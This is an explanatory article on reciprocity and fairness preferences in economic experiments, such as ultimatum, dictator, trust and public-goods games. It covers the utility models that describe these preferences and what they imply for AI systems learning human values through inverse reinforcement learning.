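# Human reciprocity and fairness preferences as a target for AI value learning

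## Economic games, social preferences and learning values from behaviour

Social preferences are preferences that give weight to other people's payoffs or conduct as well as to one's own payoff. Economists study them mostly with small games, played for real money, in which a selfish player would choose differently from one who cares about others. They have run thousands of these experiments since the early 1980s and have written a family of mathematical functions to describe the results. Some artificial intelligence researchers now use these experiments and functions because they want AI systems to learn what people value from their behaviour, which includes sharing, returning favours and getting even.

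Two strangers have 10 dollars to divide. One proposes to keep 8 and give the other 2. The other can accept or refuse, but if she refuses, neither of them gets anything. She refuses. An AI system trying to learn her values from this choice could explain it in several ways. She may dislike unequal shares, she may have been punishing someone who had treated her badly, she may like to see others lose money, or she may have misread the screen. The system would act differently on her behalf under each explanation.

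### The games

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. A selfish dictator keeps everything. Engel's (2011) meta-analysis, *Dictator games*, found that about 64% of dictators gave something and that the average gift was about 28% of the sum.

The ultimatum game, used in the case above, adds a veto for the responder. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount the rules allow. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that people usually offer 40 to 50% of the total and that responders almost always accept such offers, but that acceptance drops quickly towards zero below 20%.

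In the trust game, an investor may send some of her money to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever she sends, and the trustee decides how much to return. *Aging and wisdom* explains that a selfish trustee would return nothing, and that an investor who expected this would send nothing. In the original experiment, by Berg and colleagues, investors sent 51.6% of their money and trustees returned about 90% of the amount invested. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* cites these figures and reports lower ones of its own.

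In a public-goods game, each member of a group decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. Each contribution increases the group's total payoff but returns less to the contributor than she put in, so a selfish player contributes nothing. Experimenters usually find a mixture: free-riders who give nothing, conditional cooperators who give if others do, and some who give regardless.

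In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect, and the second sees the first's choice before choosing. The second mover always earns more by defecting, so two selfish players would be expected to defect. Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, asked 96 students in Zurich for their choices in both roles. As second movers, 38% matched whatever the first mover did and 47% always defected, while 56% cooperated as first movers.

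These figures depend considerably on the design of the experiment. Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's meta-study in 2014 and upheld most of it, but found that dictators give less when the rules also allow them to take. When Güth and Tietz auctioned the roles in the ultimatum game, so that proposers had paid for their position, equal splits almost vanished and offers settled near a third. Rejection rates also vary. In the small brain-recording experiment reported in *The impact of unfairness experience on cooperative behavior*, participants rejected 42% of the most unfair offers, well below what the survey figures would suggest. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount investors sent depended on whether payment was random and whether their partner was simulated. The selfish prediction therefore doesn't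 describe people in general, although it does fit a large minority, and no single percentage deserves much weight.

### Inferring a weight from a choice

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Nobody needs to have these numbers in their head; the function is a compact description of how someone chooses. The simplest one that allows for social preferences is

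U = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other's payoff.

Here w is the weight a person puts on the other's payoff. It is 0 for a selfish person, 0.5 for someone who counts both people equally, and negative for someone who wants the other to have less.

*Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022) uses this function to study second movers in the sequential prisoner's dilemma. In one game, if both players cooperate, each gets 500 points. If the second mover defects after the first has cooperated, he gets 800 and the first mover gets 20. His utility is 500 from cooperating and 800(1 − w) + 20w, or 800 − 780w, from defecting, so cooperating is better when w exceeds 300/780, about 0.38. In another game he gets 600 for defecting instead of 800, which lowers the threshold to 100/580, about 0.17. A player who cooperates in the 600-point game and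 defects in the 800-point game therefore has a w between 0.17 and 0.38, provided that this function describes him and he makes no mistakes.

People do make mistakes, and they also choose differently on different days, so most models replace "picks the best option" with a noisy choice rule. The usual one is the softmax or Boltzmann rule, which *Showing versus Doing* (2026) applies to an expert whose goals an observer is trying to learn:

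P(a) = exp(U(a)/λ) / Σ exp(U(a′)/λ),

where the sum runs over all the available options a′. Better options are more likely, and λ measures the noise. As λ approaches zero the person always picks the best option; as λ grows very large the choice becomes a coin toss.

Suppose an observer thinks the second mover in the 800-point game is equally likely to be selfish (w = 0) or even-handed (w = 0.5), and then sees him cooperate. With λ = 100, a selfish player would cooperate about 5% of the time and an even-handed one about 71% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he is even-handed rises from 50% to 94%. With λ = 1,000, the two types would cooperate about 43% and 52% of the time, and the probability rises only to 55%. The observer's conclusion depends as much on how careless they assume people are as on the choice itself.

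That problem came up in real data. Across eight games, Baader and colleagues found that people returned cooperation more often when defecting would gain them less or would cost the first mover more. They showed that purely selfish players who sometimes err would produce the same pattern as players who care about others. They then had 97 second movers play 64 games each, which was enough to estimate each person's weight and noise separately, using a bell-shaped error term in place of softmax. About two thirds had a weight reliably above zero.

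Refusing 2 dollars out of 10 is harder to explain with this function. Accepting gives the responder a utility of 2(1 − w) + 8w, or 2 + 6w, and refusing gives zero, so refusing is better only if w is below −1/3. On this reading, the woman would give up money to make a stranger poorer. But if the same woman gives away money as a dictator, w must be at least 0.5, since she loses a dollar for every dollar she gives. No fixed weight fits both choices, so economists proposed functions in which the weight depends on who is ahead, or on how kindly the other person has behaved.

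### Value learning and inverse reinforcement learning

In value learning, an AI system infers what people value from their choices, statements or feedback, instead of being told. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls inverse reinforcement learning the primary paradigm for value learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program observes behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. This is useful because nobody knows how to write down a reward function for, say, scrambling an egg.

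The calculation about the second mover was a simple case of inverse reinforcement learning, with one choice and two candidate reward functions. In the full problem, an action has consequences that unfold over time, so the softmax rule uses each action's long-run value instead of its immediate utility. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that econometricians had been working on nearly the same problem with the same formula, which they call the multinomial logit. The two fields can interpret the noise differently. Econometricians take it to represent things that the person knows but the analyst cannot see, so a choice that looks like a mistake to the analyst may have been sensible.

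A program could also copy what people do without estimating what they want. Rawat and Rust explain that a copy is reliable only where the future resembles the record, whereas an estimate of preferences can, if it is right, predict choices in circumstances that have never arisen. Their example is Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. The tax had varied too little to show how drivers would respond to a lower rate, so economists estimated what drivers wanted from their cars and used that to predict their response. The same survey describes what is probably the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

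Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so even unlimited observations may not single out one of them. This identification problem gets worse when several people interact. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that the same action may come from a wish to help, to harm or to manipulate. They model each agent as having its own wants plus a positive or negative weight on everyone else's, and try to recover both from behaviour.

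### From the ultimatum experiment to machine learning

Werner Güth had written about ultimatum bargaining as a theorist in 1976. In September 1977, his first month as a professor in Cologne, the organisers of a workshop he attended gave him 1,000 German marks for experiments. *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reported the resulting experiment, in which the stakes were 4 or 10 marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, proposers offered 37% on average, and seven of the 21 offered an equal split. A week later, when they had some experience, they offered 32%, and responders refused five of the 21 offers.

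The refusals revealed more about players' motives than the generous offers did. A proposer may offer half only for fear of a refusal, and someone who cooperates in a social dilemma may want the larger total. A responder who refuses money leaves both players poorer, so neither self-interest nor a preference for efficiency can explain the refusal. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton replied in 1985 that standard theory predicted behaviour reasonably well when bargaining had two rounds. A long series of experiments on alternating offers followed, and most contradicted their claim.

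Theorists then wrote utility functions to fit this behaviour. Matthew Rabin published a model of kindness and retaliation in 1993. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published one based on dislike of unequal payoffs in 1999, and Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels published a related model in 2000. Güth and Kocher counted 27 mentions of the ultimatum game in Fehr and Schmidt's paper and 53 in Bolton and Ockenfels's.

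Inverse reinforcement learning developed separately from the economists' models of social preferences, starting with work by Stuart Russell in 1998 and by Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000. Later work has connected the two. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the method to repeated public-goods games, and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) draws on those models to study artificial agents with altruistic and fairness preferences of their own.

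### Predicting people, inferring their values and choosing an AI's values

Work of this kind may aim to find the model that best predicts what people will do, to establish which model of their preferences an observer could infer from their choices, or to decide which preferences an AI system ought to act on. These aims are easy to confuse because they share the same mathematics.

A model can predict people's choices well without establishing what they value. In the eight games of Baader and colleagues, selfishness with errors and concern for others gave the same broad pattern. Someone who only wanted a forecast would not need to know which was true, but someone who wanted to help the players would, because a selfish player who cooperated by mistake would have preferred to keep the money. A model can also fit perfectly while predicting nothing. Miettinen and colleagues observe that a "model"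 on which people are indifferent between all options is consistent with every possible choice. The purely selfish model, which does rule out some choices, fitted about 28% of their observations.

An inference that is sound in one setting may also predict behaviour poorly in another. More than 70% of the participants in the eight-game experiments changed their strategy as second movers at least once, so an observer who classified a player as a "conditional cooperator" after one game would often have been wrong about how that player behaved in another game.

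Which preferences an AI should act on is a separate question from which preferences people have. Güth and Kocher note that, given how often people refuse low offers, proposers earn most by offering between 40% and half. A proposer who cared only about money and predicted people well would therefore make much the same offer as a fair-minded one. An AI system could likewise know that people refuse insulting offers, and plan around it, without wanting to punish anybody itself. A designer who decides that an AI should never retaliate still has to find out whether people do, because an AI that expected people to be as forgiving as itself would make offers that they turn down.

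Even if further observation proved that the woman who refused the 2 dollars really did have a weight below −1/3, it would not follow that a machine should help her make strangers poorer. Villin and Dimitrakakis argue that an AI must also evaluate whether the preferences it infers are good for society. But that evaluation still depends on inferring the preferences correctly. In their work, policies meant to be altruistic could turn out adversarial when the estimates confused what agents wanted for themselves with how much they cared about others.

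## Inequity aversion as a preference over outcomes

The woman who refuses 2 dollars out of 10 would end up with less than the other player if she accepted. When she gives money away as a dictator, she starts with more. A dislike of unequal payoffs, whether she has the smaller share or the larger one, would explain both choices. Economists call this inequity aversion. It is a distributional preference, meaning that it depends only on who ends up with what, not on how the payoffs came about or what anybody intended.

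### The Fehr–Schmidt function

For two players, Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed the utility function

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0),

where x is the person's own payoff and y is the other player's. The term with α counts only when she is behind, and it subtracts α for every dollar of the gap. The term with β does the same when she is ahead. Economists often call α envy and β guilt.

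Suppose one player gets 7 dollars and the other gets 3, and both have α = 1 and β = 0.6. The poorer player's utility is 3 − 4 = −1, so she would rather they both had nothing. The richer player's utility is 7 − 0.6 × 4 = 4.6, so he would prefer 5 dollars each.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, because earlier survey work had found that people mind being behind more than being ahead. They put no upper limit on α but assume that β lies between 0 and 1. Someone with β = 0.5 doesn't care whether she keeps a dollar or gives it to a poorer player. Someone with β = 1 would throw a dollar away just to reduce her lead, and they consider this very implausible. A negative β would describe someone who enjoys being ahead. They believe that such people exist but leave them out, since they would hardly change the outcome of the games they study.

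In larger groups, each person compares herself with every other member and averages the gaps. She ignores inequality among the others.

The function is a version of the earlier weighted utility in which the weight w on the other player's payoff depends on who is ahead. Rearranging gives w = −α when the woman is behind and w = β when she is ahead. Her refusal therefore implies that α is above 1/3, and her gift implies that β is at least 0.5. If α can't be smaller than β, her α must also be at least 0.5, and she should also refuse an offer of 2.40.

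That last figure comes from working out the lowest offer a responder will accept. If she accepts an offer s below 5, the proposer keeps 10 − s and she is behind by 10 − 2s. If she refuses, her utility is zero. So she accepts only if

s − α(10 − 2s) ≥ 0, which means s ≥ 10α/(1 + 2α).

The threshold is 2.5 for α = 0.5, 3.33 for α = 1 and 4 for α = 2, and it approaches 5 as α grows without reaching it. She always accepts 5 or more, because once she is ahead she could only equalize the payoffs by destroying her larger share. A proposer offers half by preference if his β is above 0.5, and if it is lower he offers only as much as he thinks he needs to.

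### Shares, totals and the worst off

Bolton and Ockenfels (2000), in *ERC*, also assumed that people care about their own payoff and their relative standing, but they measured standing by a person's share of the total. In a group of n people, she wants a share of 1/n, which amounts to comparing her payoff with the group's average. A simple version for two players is

U = a × own payoff − (b/2) × (own share − 1/2)².

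The squared term means that small departures from equality barely reduce utility, while large ones reduce it substantially. A dictator with 10 dollars and b = 50a keeps 7 and gives 3. Under the Fehr–Schmidt function, he would give nothing if β is below 0.5 and exactly half if it is above. In an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, about 20% of dictators gave nothing, 60% gave something less than half and 20% gave half. The Fehr–Schmidt function does not account for the 60%. Nor does the Bolton–Ockenfels function account for those who gave exactly half, because the first dollar a dictator takes beyond an equal split adds almost no disutility from unfairness. Fehr and Schmidt point out that a curved guilt term would fix the problem in their model but make the algebra harder.

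The two models also differ on whom to punish. Say three people have 4, 4 and 10 dollars, and one of the two with 4 can remove 3 dollars from either of the others. Her share of the total rises from 4/18 to 4/15 either way, so under Bolton and Ockenfels's function she is indifferent between the two targets. Under Fehr and Schmidt's, she would remove it from the person with 10, since making the other person with 4 poorer would only add guilt. People who punish in public-goods games mostly want to target the free-rider, so Fehr and Schmidt's pairwise comparison seems to describe them better.

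Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, dropped the dislike of being behind. The distributional part of their model is

U = (1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × [δ × lowest payoff + (1 − δ) × total payoff].

Here λ is how much the person cares about the group, and δ divides that concern between the worst-off member and the total. When she is behind one other player, she is the worst off, so she values his payoff only because it adds to the total. When she is ahead, she also values it because he is the worst off. Her weight on his payoff is therefore larger when she is ahead, but it is never negative. She would never refuse positive offers, so Charness and Rabin needed a separate reciprocity term to explain why people refuse them.

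### The sign of the weight

These preferences differ in the weight a person puts on the other's payoff in each position.

| Preference | Weight when behind | Weight when ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | zero | zero |
| Inequity aversion | negative | positive |
| Altruism | positive | positive |
| Efficiency-seeking | positive | positive |
| Charness–Rabin | zero or positive | positive, and larger |
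| Spite | negative | negative |

An inequity-averse responder and a spiteful one can refuse exactly the same offers, so telling them apart requires a choice in which the responder is ahead. Altruism and efficiency-seeking are both described by weights on the other person's payoff that have the same signs and differ only in size. Someone who cares only about the total puts a weight of 0.5 on the other person's payoff, whether she is ahead or behind. She would be indifferent to transferring a dollar, but would give one up if the other person received $1.10.

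Labels and the sign of α vary between authors. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, use "altruistic" for someone who puts a positive weight on the other person's payoff when behind and none when ahead, and they call positive weights in both positions a concern for efficiency. They also warn that some papers, following Charness and Rabin, use α for the weight when behind. In those papers, an α of 0.4 means that someone would like a richer person to have more, whereas in Fehr and Schmidt's notation it means they would like that person to have less. Copying the number from one notation into a formula that uses the other would therefore misrepresent a generous person as envious.

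### Levelling down

A man and a woman have 5 dollars each, and he could receive 4 more at nobody's expense. If her α is 0.5, his gain would lower her utility from 5 to 3, so she would block it if she could. She would even prefer 4 dollars each to 5 for herself and 9 for him. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means reducing inequality by taking from the better off without giving anything to anyone.

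While she is behind, she will give up a dollar if this takes at least (1 + α)/α dollars from him, which is 3 dollars for α = 0.5, 2 for α = 1 and 1.25 for α = 4. Bolton and Ockenfels's function also implies that she would block his gain if blocking were free, because the gain would reduce her share from a half to 5/14. Under Charness and Rabin's function, she would welcome his gain as long as she put any weight on their total payoff.

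Some people do level down. James Fowler and his colleagues gave group members random incomes and let them spend their own money to change each other's. People paid to reduce the incomes of richer members and raise those of poorer ones, even though the game involved no cooperation. Fehr and Schmidt suggested a test in which several proposers compete for one responder, and the proposer whose offer she picks can then withdraw it, leaving everyone with nothing. A selfish or altruistic proposer would never withdraw, but an inequity-averse one might if he had offered her most of the money. The responder could therefore be safer accepting an equal split than a higher offer.

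Fehr and Schmidt meant their function to describe choices, and it gives strange results as a measure of welfare. If both people have α = 1 and β = 0.6, the free 4 dollars lower the sum of their utilities from 10 to 7.6. The sum falls whenever α + β is greater than 1. An AI system that had learned these two utility functions perfectly and maximised their sum would destroy the money.

### Luck and effort

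Inequality that comes from luck is the easier case for these models. Fehr and Schmidt treated an equal split as the fair outcome because participants arrive at the laboratory as equals, know nothing about each other and get their roles at random, so none of them has a claim to a larger share.

The source of the inequality matters even in the ultimatum game. Sally Blount compared offers chosen by a proposer with offers generated by a random device. Some responders refused unequal offers in both cases, which supports a dislike of unequal outcomes themselves. But responders demanded significantly more when a person had made the offer. In the Fehr–Schmidt function, the lowest offer a responder accepts depends only on α, so α must have changed with the source of the offer, which shouldn't happen if α measures only an attitude to outcomes. Fehr and Schmidt accept this. Their model doesn't explain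 why α is positive, and they allow that it may partly reflect a wish to punish bad intentions.

The function also does not account for effort. Suppose two people do the same job for 10 dollars an hour, and one works seven hours while the other works three. If the one who earned 70 dollars has β = 0.6, the function implies that she would want to give the other 20 dollars so that both had 50. Yet many people would consider the original payments fair.

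John List varied the dictator game so that dictators could take money as well as give it. When the experimenter had handed out the money, about 40% of dictators took everything they could and only 10% gave anything. When both players had earned their money by stuffing envelopes, more than two thirds of dictators neither gave nor took. A dictator whose guilt parameter β is below 0.5 should have taken everything in both cases. An observer who estimated guilt and envy from choices about unearned money would therefore poorly predict choices about earned money.

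One could repair the function by measuring inequality relative to what each person deserves, but applying it would then require knowing more than the payoffs. Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Social Preferences*, review how merit, luck and equality of opportunity change people's distributional preferences. People also don't share a single standard of desert that the formula could use. *Experimental Evidence on Attitudes Toward Inequality and Fairness* (2025) documents differences in what people consider fair, both within and between countries.

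### The dispute over the original values

To predict what a group will do, the model needs values of α and β for everyone in it. Fehr and Schmidt chose four types to match the results of ultimatum experiments.

| Share of people | α | β | Lowest acceptable offer out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | any |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 | 3.33 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 | 4.44 |

A selfish proposer facing this population would earn the most by offering a third. Ninety per cent of responders would accept, which gives him $6 on average, compared with $4.50 if he offered a quarter.

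Fehr and Schmidt then asked whether the same population could explain behavior in other games. In experiments that Roth and colleagues ran in four countries, nine proposers competed to make an offer to one responder, who ended up with the whole sum. The model implies this result for any values of α and β, because no proposer can prevent inequality by holding back, so each would rather win. In public-goods games without punishment, the model predicts that almost everyone will contribute nothing, and 73% of people did. When players could pay to punish each other, about 80% contributed everything. The model allows full cooperation in 61% of randomly drawn groups of four.

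Shaked (2006), in *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory*, argued that this explained very little. An offer of half shows only that a proposer's β is at least 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt chose 0.6, the lowest value that makes cooperation work in the punishment game, one of the games they wanted to explain. According to Shaked, they later acknowledged that the data had influenced their choice. Their ultimatum data also didn't show whether people with a high α had a high β too. The punishment game needs people with both, who cooperate and pay to punish those who don't, and Fehr and Schmidt assumed that α and β were perfectly correlated. Finally, their proof for that game covers a population made up of these enforcers and purely selfish players, but 30% of their own population is neither.

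Ken Binmore joined the criticism in *Experimental economics* (Binmore and Shaked, 2010), which used inequity aversion as a case study in how the field should tighten its methods. Binmore and Shaked objected that Fehr and Schmidt had changed their parameter values when new data came in. In three later papers on contracts, 60% of people have α = β = 0 and 40% have α = 2 and β = 0.6, which doubles the share of responders who would accept any offer, however low.

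Fehr and Schmidt (2009) replied in *On Inequity Aversion* that they had used two types because four made the algebra too tedious, and that they had kept the two-type version fixed across all three papers. They said they had never claimed to have found a unique distribution and had described the original exercise as a "rather crude" first test. They also attacked the alternative that Binmore and Shaked preferred, in which the framing of an experiment triggers one of many social norms, arguing that it could accommodate any result unless it came with a theory of which norm applies when. Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, sided with them and called the critique "deeply flawed". Binmore and Shaked answered in a rejoinder, also called *Experimental Economics*, that neither reply had challenged their facts.

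Shaked seems to be right about the 1999 numbers. If the punishment experiment helped to determine β, its results can't also count as a successful prediction, and the reply doesn't really contest this. But the model's other results, such as the outcome with competing proposers, don't depend on those numbers. Fehr and Schmidt also derived that, for any mixture of fair and selfish people, employers should do better by promising to pay a voluntary bonus once the work is done than by paying a generous wage in advance and hoping for effort. In their experiment, employers chose the bonus about 88% of the time.

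### Pooled estimates

Nunnari and Pozzi collected 289 empirical estimates of α and β from 40 articles published between 1999 and 2022, and converted them to Fehr and Schmidt's sign convention. Their averages, which give more weight to more precise estimates, are 0.467 for α (95% interval 0.302 to 0.642) and 0.331 for β (95% interval 0.266 to 0.396). Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 population had averages of 0.85 and 0.315, so their original guess was about right for guilt (β) but nearly twice the pooled estimate for envy (α). A responder with the pooled α would refuse offers below about 2.40 out of 10.

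The estimates behind these averages vary widely. Of the 145 estimates of α, 57 were zero or negative, and the unweighted median was only 0.12. Nunnari and Pozzi cite one set of results from Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk in which about 88% of people belonged to types with a slightly negative α, meaning they put some positive weight on the other person's payoff even when behind. The remaining 12% had an α of 0.437. Almost nobody in that sample resembled its average, which was close to zero. Most of the studies used college students.

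The 1999 assumptions hold up less well than the averages. Envy was larger than guilt in only 57 of the 140 pairs of estimates. The correlation between the two across these pairs was 0.04, and several studies that measured both in the same individuals also found little connection. Someone's behavior when she is behind therefore does little to predict her behavior when she is ahead, so an observer would have to see her in both positions.

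Estimates of α also depend on the kind of task. The average was 0.63 in games where the other player also made decisions. It was 0.12, with a median slightly below zero, when people chose between divisions of money and the other person was passive. The payoffs can be just as unequal in both kinds of task, but a passive person has done nothing to provoke the chooser. Nunnari and Pozzi conclude that estimates of α from games probably include reciprocity as well as a dislike of having less than the other player.

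## Reciprocity as a response to intentions

If people refuse low offers partly because of how the proposer has behaved, they should refuse the same offer more often when he could easily have made a better one. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) tested this with four small ultimatum games. In every game, the proposer could keep 8 out of 10 and give the responder 2. His alternative was to split the money equally in one game, to keep 2 and give 8 in another, and to keep all 10 in a third. In the fourth he had no alternative.

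A responder with purely distributional preferences would treat these four games the same way, because accepting leads to the same payoffs in every game, and so does refusing. Under the Fehr–Schmidt function, a responder should refuse in all four games or in none.

In a separate questionnaire for *A theory of reciprocity*, Falk and Fischbacher (2006) asked 111 students in Zurich to rate how kind various divisions of 10 francs would seem, from −100 to +100, depending on what else the other person could have done. The students' ratings fall in the same order as the refusals.

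| Alternative to 8/2 | Responders who refused 8/2 | Average kindness rating of 8/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% | −70.6 |
| 2/8 | 27% | −47.7 |
| none | 18% | −31.5 |
| 10/0 | 9% | −9.1 |

The questionnaire's menus were slightly longer in two cases: the one with 5/5 also included 2/8, and the one with 10/0 also included 9/1.

Responders were almost five times as likely to refuse when the proposer could have offered an equal split as when he could have taken everything. They were also fairly lenient when his only alternative was to take the small share himself. But 18% refused even when he had no choice, so a dislike of unequal outcomes seems to account for some refusals. With only 45 responders, the difference between that 18% and the 9% who refused when he could have taken everything is four people.

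In what economists call intention-based reciprocity, people reward those they believe meant well (positive reciprocity) and harm those they believe meant ill (negative reciprocity), even if doing so leaves them worse off.

### Rabin's model

*Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (Rabin, 1993) presents a model of two-player games based on three observations: people give up money to help those who are kind to them, they give up money to hurt those who are unkind, and they do less of both as the cost rises.

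The model starts with a measure of kindness. Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to make a particular choice. His own options then amount to a menu of payoffs for the two of them. Rabin takes player 2's highest payoff on this menu and her lowest payoff among the efficient options, meaning those where neither player could get more without the other getting less. The midpoint between these two is her equitable payoff. Player 1's kindness to her is

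f₁ = (her payoff − her equitable payoff) / (her highest payoff − her lowest payoff),

where the lowest payoff in the denominator is the worst on the whole menu, efficient or not. Kindness is zero when he gives her the equitable payoff, and it can range from −1 to 1/2. If nothing he does can affect her payoff, his kindness is zero by definition.

Player 1 must also judge how kind player 2 is being to him, which depends on what she expects him to do. Someone who drives off in a shared car is being unkind if she thought her flatmate needed it, but not if she thought he was staying at home. So player 1's estimate of her kindness, written f̃₂, depends on what he thinks she is choosing and on what he thinks she expects him to choose. The latter is a second-order belief, a belief about someone else's belief.

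His utility combines the two measures:

U₁ = own payoff + f̃₂ × (1 + f₁).

If he thinks she is being kind, f̃₂ is positive and he gains by being kind in return. If he thinks she is being unkind, f̃₂ is negative and he gains by hurting her. The 1 inside the brackets does not affect his choice. Rabin included it so that unkind treatment leaves a person worse off than his payoff alone would suggest, and so that revenge makes up for only part of the loss.

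In a fairness equilibrium, each player's choice gives the highest utility available given his or her beliefs, and all of those beliefs are correct.

Rabin's version of the prisoner's dilemma shows how this works. With his scale factor set at 0.2, the payoffs are as follows, with player 1's first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 0.80, 0.80 | 0, 1.20 |
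| Player 1 defects | 1.20, 0 | 0.20, 0.20 |

Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate. Player 1 can give player 2 either 0.80 or nothing, and both options are efficient, so her equitable payoff is 0.40. His kindness to her is (0.80 − 0.40)/0.80 = 0.5 if he cooperates and −0.5 if he defects. By the same calculation, her kindness to him is 0.5. His utility is 0.80 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.55 if he cooperates and 1.20 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.45 if he defects, so he cooperates even though defecting would raise his material payoff by 0.40.

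Now suppose both expect defection. Player 1 can give her 0.20 by defecting or 1.20 by cooperating, so her equitable payoff is 0.70. His kindness to her is −0.5 if he defects and 0.5 if he cooperates, and her kindness to him is −0.5. His utility is 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.05 from defecting and 0 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.75 from cooperating, so he defects. Both outcomes are fairness equilibria for the same two people with the same preferences.

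If all the payoffs are five times as large, mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium, because cooperating gives 4.75 and defecting gives 6.25. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at any scale. The model therefore implies that fairness matters less as stakes rise, but not at what sum it stops mattering, because Rabin left the units of the payoffs open.

Someone with a fixed weight on the other's payoff couldn't behave like this. If he gives up 0.40 so that a cooperator gets 0.80 more, he should certainly give up 0.20 so that a defector gets 1.00 more. Inequity aversion, however, allows both outcomes. A player whose guilt parameter β is above 1/3 cooperates with a cooperator, and envy gives him more reason to defect against a defector.

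The two theories differ when player 2 has no option except to cooperate. The player motivated by guilt still cooperates, because the payoffs are the same as before. Rabin's player defects, because player 2 is doing him no favour. Rabin acknowledged that the psychological evidence supports this only in a milder form, and the mini-ultimatum results are consistent with that. In his model, nobody would refuse an 8/2 offer from a proposer who had no alternative, because the offer shows zero kindness, but 18% of responders refused it.

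### Utility that depends on beliefs

In ordinary game theory, a player's utility depends only on what everyone does. Rabin used another game to show that this assumption is too restrictive. In it, a man and a woman want to spend the evening together. He prefers the opera and she prefers the boxing, but each gets nothing if they go to different places.

Suppose he expects her to go to the boxing and thinks she expects him there too. She is being neither generous nor mean, so he goes to the boxing. Now suppose he still expects her to go to the boxing but thinks she expects him at the opera. In that case she is giving up her evening to spoil his, and if the stakes are low enough he would rather sit alone at the opera than give in. She does the same thing in both cases, so each of his options leads to the same outcome in both. Yet he strictly prefers the boxing in one case and the opera in the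 other, so no assignment of numbers to the outcomes could represent both preferences.

John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti had developed a framework for this in 1989, called psychological game theory. In a psychological game, utility depends on beliefs as well as actions, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution for ordinary games, no player could gain by changing only their own choice. The psychological version adds the condition that beliefs of every order match what the players do. Players take their beliefs as given rather than choosing them strategically. Geanakoplos and his colleagues analysed games whose payoffs already included emotions, whereas Rabin's formula derives the emotional payoffs from the material ones.

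The drawback is that these games often have several equilibria. Rabin's "unhappy theorem" implies that no arrangement of payoffs guarantees that people will part with good feelings towards each other. He also proved that one player can't be kind while the other is unkind in equilibrium, which rules out some outcomes that standard theory allows. In the game of chicken, standard theory predicts that one player dares and the other backs down. In Rabin's model, the player who would back down knows that the other is hurting her for his own gain, and at low stakes she prefers the collision.

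What people do depends on what they expect of each other as well as on their preferences, so knowing their preferences exactly is not enough to predict their behavior. Someone who sees two people defect can't tell whether they are selfish or are reciprocators who each expected the other to defect.

### Games in which one player moves first

Most of the experiments these models are supposed to explain have a first and a second mover, but Rabin's model ignores the order of moves. In *A Theory of Sequential Reciprocity* (2004), Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger point out that it therefore works poorly for such games. In a sequential version of the prisoner's dilemma above, the second mover might plan to cooperate whatever the first mover does. If she expects the first mover to cooperate, her plan satisfies all of Rabin's conditions, because she never has to carry out the part that deals with defection.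 So the model allows unconditional cooperation, even though a second mover who saw a defection would feel badly treated and want to retaliate.

In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory, players revise their beliefs at each point in the game to fit what has happened so far. They then reassess each other's kindness and choose what is best from there on. After a defection, the second mover no longer believes that the first mover meant well, so she defects too.

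They also measured kindness differently. Instead of a fraction, it is the amount that one player gives the other, minus a midpoint like Rabin's. Utility is

U = own payoff + Y × own kindness × believed kindness of the other,

where Y measures how much a person cares about reciprocity. Since both kindness terms are amounts of money, doubling all the payoffs doubles the material part of utility and quadruples the reciprocity part. For a fixed Y, reciprocity thus becomes more important as stakes rise, which is the opposite of what Rabin assumed.

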